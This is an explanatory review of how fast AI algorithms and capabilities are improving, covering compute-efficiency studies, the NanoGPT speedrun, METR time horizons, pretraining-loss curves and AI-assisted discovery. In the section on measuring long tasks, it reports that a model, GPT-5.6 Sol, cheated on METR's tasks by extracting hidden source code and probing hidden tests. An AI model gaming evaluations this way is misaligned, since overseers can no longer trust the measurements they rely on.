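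On the team's central estimate, the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 months to 14.3. A halving time of m months corresponds to a yearly multiple of 2^(12/m), so halving every 8 months is 2.8x a year. The ends of the interval correspond to 1.8x and about 6x, so the data were compatible with either slow or very fast progress.

Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies that better algorithms had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over those years. Measured in doublings, added compute therefore accounted for about 60% of the growth in effective compute, and better algorithms for the rest. In a second calculation, which averaged each factor's contribution to lower loss, the algorithms' share was 5% to 40%.

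The 22,000x figure comes from extending a trend. The team found no pair of models in its data that differed in efficiency by even 10,000x. The figure also depends on how the formula divides credit for a model's performance between its size and its date. Newer models used newer methods and were also much bigger, so small errors in the exponents shift a lot of credit from one to the other.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

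Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with performance on tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, by the method that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as follows:

capability = k · ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family use the same methods and differ mainly in size, so differences in their scores show the effect of compute alone. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models by subtraction and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Achieving the same gain in capability through compute alone would take about 6 times as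 much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), which is equivalent to halving the compute requirement every 4.6 months.

The scores of the most capable models rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods account for a little over half of the improvement on this measure. This share is larger than in the study of pretraining loss, possibly because benchmark scores also reflect improvements made after pretraining, or because the two studies cover different years.

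The estimate of 6x a year is very uncertain because it rests on three values of k. The first two Llama families imply progress of 5x and 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no firm reason to discard it. When statistical error is also included, their range is 1x to 50x a year, where 1x means no progress. The central estimate is at the top of the interval from the earlier study, so the two results do not contradict each other.

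The choice of models also affects the estimate. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the most efficient methods at each date, rather than the most capable ones, they got 9x a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured catch-up, meaning how quickly the least compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. For models from 2023 to 2025 it estimated 16x to 60x a year, including improvements made after pretraining. If the first model to reach a capability used compute wastefully, the next one looks like a great advance. Many observers think this was true of Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which both fall within the period. The MIRI figure is useful for judging how soon a smaller developer could reproduce a capability, but it is a poor estimate of how fast the leaders are improving.

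### Gains that grow with scale

All the estimates above use a single efficiency multiplier, which assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by trying to account for the 22,000x gain with experiments. They trained small transformers and replaced modern components with older versions. These components included the rule that adjusts the parameters during training and the way the model keeps track of word order. Most improved efficiency by less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7x over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured total was 7.9x because the improvements overlap. Including estimates from the literature for data, tokenizers (which cut text into pieces) and other innovations brought the total to about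 76x, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on scale. LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time, were the standard design before transformers arrived in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each, with C for training compute and 1.9 for the loss that no model can remove:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

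LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

On a graph with logarithmic axes these are straight lines, and the transformer's is steeper. The efficiency gain at a given loss is the horizontal distance between the lines. The lines spread apart, so no single number describes the gain. The following values, calculated by solving the two published equations for equal loss, show how the gain changes.

| Compute used by the LSTM (operations) | Compute a transformer needs for the same loss | Efficiency gain |
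|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7x |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26x |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94x |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340x |

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 3.6 with every hundredfold increase in compute, although neither design changes. The gain at 10²² operations also depends on which model is trained with that much compute. A transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10²² operations using 1/340 of the compute, but an LSTM would need roughly 3,000 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10²² operations.

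By contrast, the lines for a transformer with older components and a modern one had almost the same slope, with exponents of −0.089 and −0.093. The only other change Gundlach and colleagues studied that depended strongly on scale was a new way of dividing compute between a bigger model and more text. A 2020 scaling study had led developers to favour bigger models, until DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that the two should grow together. The 2020 advice did little harm at the sizes its researchers had tested, but more at larger ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reasonably classes the switch as the correction of a mistake, which developers can benefit from making only once.

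Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360x since LSTMs at 2023 compute levels. The transformer contributed 352x, the Chinchilla correction 3.7x, and everything else 2.6x. The total is equivalent to 2.1x a year, compared with 2.8x in the earlier study. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20x over the decade, less than the 32x that hardware gained from Moore's law.

The 3,360x figure for 2023 is an extrapolation. The experiments used about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations, and the figure assumes that the lines stay straight as compute grows by another factor of about 100,000. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total would be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. Researchers have also spent far less effort on tuning LSTMs at scale than on tuning transformers, so the LSTM line may be shallower than it should be. These problems weaken the 3,360x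 estimate much more than they weaken the finding that most of the gain depends on scale.

If it is right, some of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a steady flow of inventions came from growing computing budgets. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept increasing after 2017, without further inventions, because developers kept training bigger models. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers with one further improvement, mixture of experts, which runs only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of the series grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it is a constant 2x when measured against ordinary transformers, which makes the growth rate zero.

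The distinction matters most for forecasts in which AI takes over the research while the number of chips stays roughly fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence makes past progress a biased guide to that situation. But he argues that the bias is probably small because AI companies, he guesses, compare each new model with the previous year's methods rather than with those of 2012.

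Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model with three times as many. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3x. To remove the effect of scale, it could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 times as much compute to match that model, the gain at constant scale is 2.5x. The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the measurements, not a millionfold. Checking whether the real correction is this small would require data that the companies hold, which Davidson says they should publish.

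### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public competitions offer a more detailed record of where improvements come from. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people submitted 77 successive records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup.

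In April, METR (2026) classified every record, with help from an AI coding tool, by how original the idea was and where it came from. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new software library, produced about 21x of the 31x. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas first invented in the speedrun 1.6x, and these factors multiply. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention. It introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters, which has since been used to train large Chinese models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. A third of the later records were inventions, as fewer known methods were left to try.

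The 31x speedup in 22 months works out to more than 6x a year, but much of it came from participants catching up on years of published research. Some of the rest came from getting the chips to do the same arithmetic faster, which saves time without reducing compute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the speedrun as a separate measure of algorithmic progress and compares the speedrun with the original training of GPT-2 in 2019. According to METR, this analysis and one by Parker Whitfill both find that the number of operations needed has fallen by only 1.6x to 1.7x a year. Scale dependence would predict a low rate for such a small model.

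Four of the 77 records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, credit an AI agent together with a person. The agents came from four companies or teams that build systems specifically for this kind of research. One of them, Station, found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but it does not conclude that AI has shallower ideas than people, because the human records from the same months look similar. Nobody has published how much computing power the agents used, how closely people directed them or how many attempts failed.

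People, too, spend much of their effort on failed attempts. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a later analysis in which METR estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work. Contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. METR (2026) warned in July that reports of AI contributions to such problems are biased towards successes, which makes it hard to judge how large those contributions are relative to human effort.

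Larger trials with general-purpose agents soon followed. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Participants could change only the training rule and some settings. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human best of 2,990.

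Human competitors later regained the lead. On a subsequent Prime Intellect leaderboard, the human record was 2,600 steps, and the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 2,726 after almost nine days of work. That closed 82% of the gap between the starting point of 3,290 steps and the human record. AI agents can clearly find improvements to training methods at this scale, but the speedrun cannot show whether they can find improvements whose benefit grows with model size.

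### Algorithms and compute at Anthropic

Most companies keep the training compute of their commercial models secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. In December 2026 Anthropic released some information about its own models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high.

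backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the count in Kaplan's statement covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Another user replies that "most" models could still exclude the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable. The statement also gives no yearly rate, so it doesn't establish whether 3x or 10x is closer to the truth.

Outside estimates of algorithmic progress depend on public estimates of compute. Ho and colleagues estimated the quality of a model's methods by subtracting the contribution of its compute from its capability, so overestimating compute makes the methods look worse than they are. If they had credited a model with three times its real compute, for example, they would have underestimated its methods by 0.18 units of capability, or about seven months of algorithmic progress at their rate. If public overestimates have grown over time, the true rate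 is higher than their estimate of 6x.

In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. One company's efficiency may therefore be a poor guide to the whole industry. He also expected that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow. One guess, from the essay *My picture of the present in AI*, is that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress, which is consistent with Redwood Research's figure of two thirds.

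Compute is still important. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The total compute that a company uses can grow quickly even while the size of its final training run stays flat.

### What the estimates leave out

The published rates look less contradictory beside a description of what each one measures.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Fall in compute per year | Halving time |
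|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Matching one image classifier | 1.7x | 15 months |
| Speedrun analyses, from 2019 | Training a small language model to a fixed loss | 1.6x–1.7x | 16–18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Pretraining, rebuilt from known innovations | 2.1x | 11 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2012–2023 | Pretraining to a given loss | 2.8x | 8 months |
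| Ho and colleagues, up to 2025 | Reaching a given benchmark performance | 6x | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Catching up with an existing capability | 16x–60x | 2–3 months |

The fastest rates come from methods that include improvements made after pretraining, which loss does not measure. Ranking models by loss can therefore put them in the wrong order. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's capability index.

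Reasoning models also shift some computing from training to use. They work through a problem at length before answering, which takes inference compute, the computing done each time someone uses a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at a substantially higher cost per answer. An estimate that counts only training compute includes the benefit but leaves out the extra inference compute. For someone who uses the model heavily, the overall saving could be much smaller than tenfold, or even negative.

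The 2024 study could not separate the effect of newer models learning more from the same text from the effect of better text, so its 2.8x figure covers both. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they note that one modern dataset's creators claim a tenfold efficiency gain, while most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another. Datasets are hard to compare by loss because a model tends to do best on text that resembles its training data. If better data explains much of the recent progress, faster programmers will speed up progress only if they can also produce better data.

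Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make the small model look more efficient than it is. The small model may need little compute to train, but only because the larger one has already been trained. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their calculation. Training on text written by other models raises the same difficulty, and outsiders often cannot tell how much such text a developer used.

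All these estimates also leave out the experiments that led to the better methods. In Prime Intellect's two-week trial, the agents made about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 hours of chip time to improve on the human figure by 2%. The discovery would save as much compute as the trial used only after about 500,000 more training runs of the same size. It would do so much sooner if the same method also reduced the compute needed for one enormous run by 2%, which is why laboratories run small experiments.

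Experiments of that kind are least reliable for the methods that matter most at scale. An innovation such as the transformer may seem to help little in a small test, or even to do harm, so finding the next one could require large and expensive trials. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. If so, a slowdown in the supply of chips would hold back algorithms as well as training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how they allocate their compute. With a few years of these figures from several companies, researchers could begin to estimate how much experimental compute a given gain in efficiency requires.

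## Whether progress has sped up: capability scores, task length and pretraining loss

Outsiders rarely know how much compute a company used, but they can check whether its models are improving faster than before. Three public measures cover enough years for this: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and, since November 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss. All three show faster progress than in 2023. The ECI and the time horizon began rising faster in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss began to fall faster only in early 2026.

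### Testing for a change in trend

The simplest test compares one straight line with two lines that join at a bend. A single line needs two numbers, a starting level and a slope. Joined lines need two more, the second slope and the date of the bend. The extra numbers let the joined lines fit at least as well even when the trend hasn't changed, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify them. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for judging this, adds a penalty for each extra number that depends on the amount of data. With 13 data points, the joined lines must reduce the sum of squared errors by about a third to be preferred under this criterion.

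An analyst who tries every date for the bend and keeps the one that fits best has many chances to find a bend by luck. If that date is near the end of the data, the slope after it depends on a handful of models, so one unusual release can change it a lot.

Whether progress appears to have sped up can also depend on the scale, because a series that bends on one scale may be straight on another. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers plot their logarithm, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. A bend in that line means that the doubling time has changed. ECI and loss have no equally obvious scale.

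Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more demanding test based on prediction. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, used them to predict later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The curves included a single line, separate lines for reasoning models and others, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It judged them mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. It also removed individual observations, or blocks of a tenth of the data, to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

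Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, because gains that would once have come with the next big model now appear sooner. Epoch AI allowed for this by filling in daily values between releases, and its main conclusions held.

### Capability scores

Epoch AI's study found that progress sped up on three of four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

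For the fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, a single line fit best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a real speed-up. The three measures that showed a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so the speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

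Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it moved once to a faster steady rate or is still accelerating, and those two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

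Progress may have sped up again. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is about seven points above a line that starts at the first reasoning model's score and rises by 14 points a year. One score is weak evidence of another speedup, especially as the published ranges for recent models extend about three points in either direction. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the index's two leading models and four others on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

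The overall trend also hides differences between companies. In a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend did not change then, but its slope also roughly doubled in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Anthropic simply began later. That would also explain why METR measured a rough doubling of speed at Anthropic, even if AI systems contributed little to the research.

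Epoch AI's table of scores gives this argument some support, but the size of the speed-up depends heavily on which model ends the second period. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year. If the second period ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the rate is only 16 points a year.

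### The length of tasks

To calculate a time horizon, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection, mostly of software problems. AI agents then attempt the tasks. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t equals H. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is H × 0.25^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

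METR originally found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at roughly a working week.

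A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by 10. Going from GPT-5's three hours to a 40-hour week would have taken 26 months at the older seven-month rate, but it took no more than 15. Most of the change in the doubling time had happened by mid-2025, however, so the time horizon shows little sign of a sharp new break in 2026.

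### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Models have improved faster than METR could build harder tests. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. According to an analysis METR (2026) published in March, none of the tasks took more than 30 hours. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50% is outside the range of the data and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. METR therefore warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had before the November update.

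Even within the tested range, a model's horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, because a different mix of tasks would have given a different result. At the current pace, that is almost four months of progress either way. In the March analysis, reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve also lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten a logistic curve, which pushes the two horizons apart.

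The human times are uncertain too. METR treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact, and used rougher estimates for tasks that no tester completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

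The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the trend unchanged. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend. For example, if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may have been easier to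 achieve for this reason, but this can't explain growth since GPT-5, whose horizon was already about three hours.

Cheating is a newer problem. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to one task, and on another it used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

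Long projects also tend to involve judgement, which is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement in the November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on programming tasks therefore does not mean that AI can replace a researcher for a week.

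### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids the problem of running out of difficult tasks, because even the best models still predict text imperfectly. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures hoping that AI companies would use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reproduces the chart, which runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unnamed internal model.

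Cotra and Denain fitted two joined lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year on the first line and about 17% a year on the second. The ratio is uncertain because the second line covers less than a year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on the fitting method.

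A scaling law shows why such a steep fall is surprising:

L = E + R, where R = a · C^(−α)

As before, E is the loss that no model can remove. R is the part that better training can still reduce, C is effective compute, and a and α are constants. If effective compute grows by the same factor each year, R shrinks by the same percentage each year. Because that percentage applies to a smaller R each time, the curve should gradually flatten.

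If a developer's effective compute grows 9x a year and α is 0.093, the value Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers, then R falls by about 18% a year. After three years, both R and the yearly fall in loss are a little over half their original size.

OpenAI's curve became steeper instead. How much faster effective compute must have grown depends on R. Outsiders do not know R, so the calculations below use the same exponent with three guesses for R.

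| Loss that training can still reduce (R) | Growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Growth since then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.3x a year | 5.4x a year |
| 0.5 | 1.6x a year | 29x a year |
| 0.25 | 2.6x a year | 820x a year |

The first row describes a return to fairly ordinary growth after an unusually slow period, while the last would require an extraordinary breakthrough. The exponent comes from small models trained on other text, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the slow years need an explanation as much as the fast one does. Published estimates put algorithmic progress in pretraining at 2.1x to 2.8x a year. If OpenAI's effective compute grew by only 1.3x or 1.6x a year, its pretraining was lagging behind that rate even before counting any growth in its computing budget.

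### Was OpenAI catching up?

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was recovering from a pretraining problem of its own. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research. On this account, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply two years of accumulated improvements and use computing power for which it had lacked a successful method. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is certainly true.

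The individual results fit this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, released 14 months later. Some of the improvement in 2026 therefore only brought loss back to a level OpenAI had already reached with a bigger model.

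Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The companies tested their models on different text, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not the sizes of the falls. If something affecting the whole industry had caused all of OpenAI's sevenfold change, Anthropic's curve should probably have bent more sharply.

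AI-driven research is one possible industry-wide cause. AI agents were much better programmers in 2026 than in 2024 and could have helped both companies find better training methods. But the timing makes this a weaker explanation for the start of the break. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, so a model released in March 2026 must have begun training in 2025, after most of the research behind it was finished. The best AI tools then had time horizons of a few hours; AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AI help is a more plausible explanation for models trained later in 2026, but loss curves alone can't separate its effect from those of more chips and better human ideas.

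OpenAI's choice of test data could also have exaggerated the break. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and newer models may train more heavily on code, so their loss on it could fall quickly without a similar improvement on other text. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov checked whether the choice of text matters using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Losses on code, web text and miscellaneous material correlated strongly, and the choice made little difference to Ivanov's results. That makes the concern less serious, although OpenAI's training data may have changed in ways that the open models' data did not.

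Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, and the model predicts the whole text equally well, the average loss per token rises by 11%. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early trend look too flat, but it would not explain a sudden improvement two years later.

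Finally, the horizontal axis shows release dates, so a shorter delay between training and release would make progress look faster. If the delay shrank by five months between February and November 2026, fourteen months of progress would appear in nine. The slope would then be about 1.6 times as steep, far short of seven times. A recovery at OpenAI, perhaps on top of a smaller speed-up across the industry, best explains the available data.

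### Why loss and capability scores disagree

Lorica compared GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores in Epoch AI's current table are 18 points apart, which is more than a year of progress at 14 points a year. Techkoll cites Kaplan's explanation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability scores while hardly changing loss.

In 2026, by contrast, pretraining loss fell much faster, but METR found no matching break in the trend of ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI). In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Kinniment and two colleagues at METR suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. A model can improve at this without getting better at predicting text. Models can write at length when tested for either index, so their scores depend on this skill as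 well as on the knowledge gained in pretraining.

This could keep ECI on a straight line. In a hypothetical case, reinforcement learning adds 12 points in 2025 and better pretraining adds 2, then in 2026 they add 6 and 8. The total is 14 points in both years, even though pretraining progress has sped up fourfold. METR's note offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, and it received less review than METR's full reports. Nobody has yet published a measurement of the two contributions for OpenAI's models.

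Ivanov predicted each open model's ECI score from its pretraining loss and release date, using models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. He therefore estimates that about half of the progress happened without any improvement in loss (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

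Loss may still give early warning of faster progress, because reinforcement learning gets better results from a better base model. Kaplan writes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If OpenAI's recent improvements have not yet had their full effect, capability scores should begin to rise faster in 2027. If they do not, that would be evidence that loss on OpenAI's code is a poor guide to what its models can do.

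### Looking for faster discovery

Measurements of AI models are only indirect evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for effects on research in public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. METR marked January 2026 as a possible turning point and looked for changes in slope. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

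Reported security vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. The maintainers of OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, disclosed 39 by 5 August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. METR confirmed that AI had found 18 of the 39. Reported vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox rose from 210 in 2025 to 342 by early August 2026. The danger has not necessarily risen as much. The security firm VulnCheck found that newly reported vulnerabilities rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers can exploit a vulnerability months or years after it is reported, so the second figure may still catch up.

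Mathematics had also sped up, but METR found it difficult to measure by how much. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to a leading preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743. The number of papers is a poor measure of their importance, so METR also checked established lists of open problems. AI had helped solve three of the listed problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. Progress was also faster on a larger collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but METR could not explain why the increase began in 2024, and the dates were unreliable.

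METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area that matters most for faster AI development. It examined seven records, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, and the best proven limit on the work needed to multiply large matrices. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems, became 13% faster with its 2024 release but less than 1% faster with the next. AI set a record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, cutting the time by about 23%, but human competitors had made improvements of similar size.

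METR calls this result a puzzle, because researchers had reported using AI to improve several algorithms at little cost. People may have spent far more money searching for vulnerabilities, or some problems may suit language models better. Secrecy may matter even more, since a software maintainer has to disclose a vulnerability for users to install the repair, whereas an AI company gains by keeping a better training method to itself. The companies have described a few internal gains. Google DeepMind used its AlphaEvolve system to speed up an important calculation, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%, and OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with work that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps the public develop frontier language models, so public contests may show less than its own researchers can achieve with AI.

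## Controlled trials of AI tools with software developers

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results. This can isolate the effect of AI tools, which public records of discoveries cannot do because much else changed at the same time.

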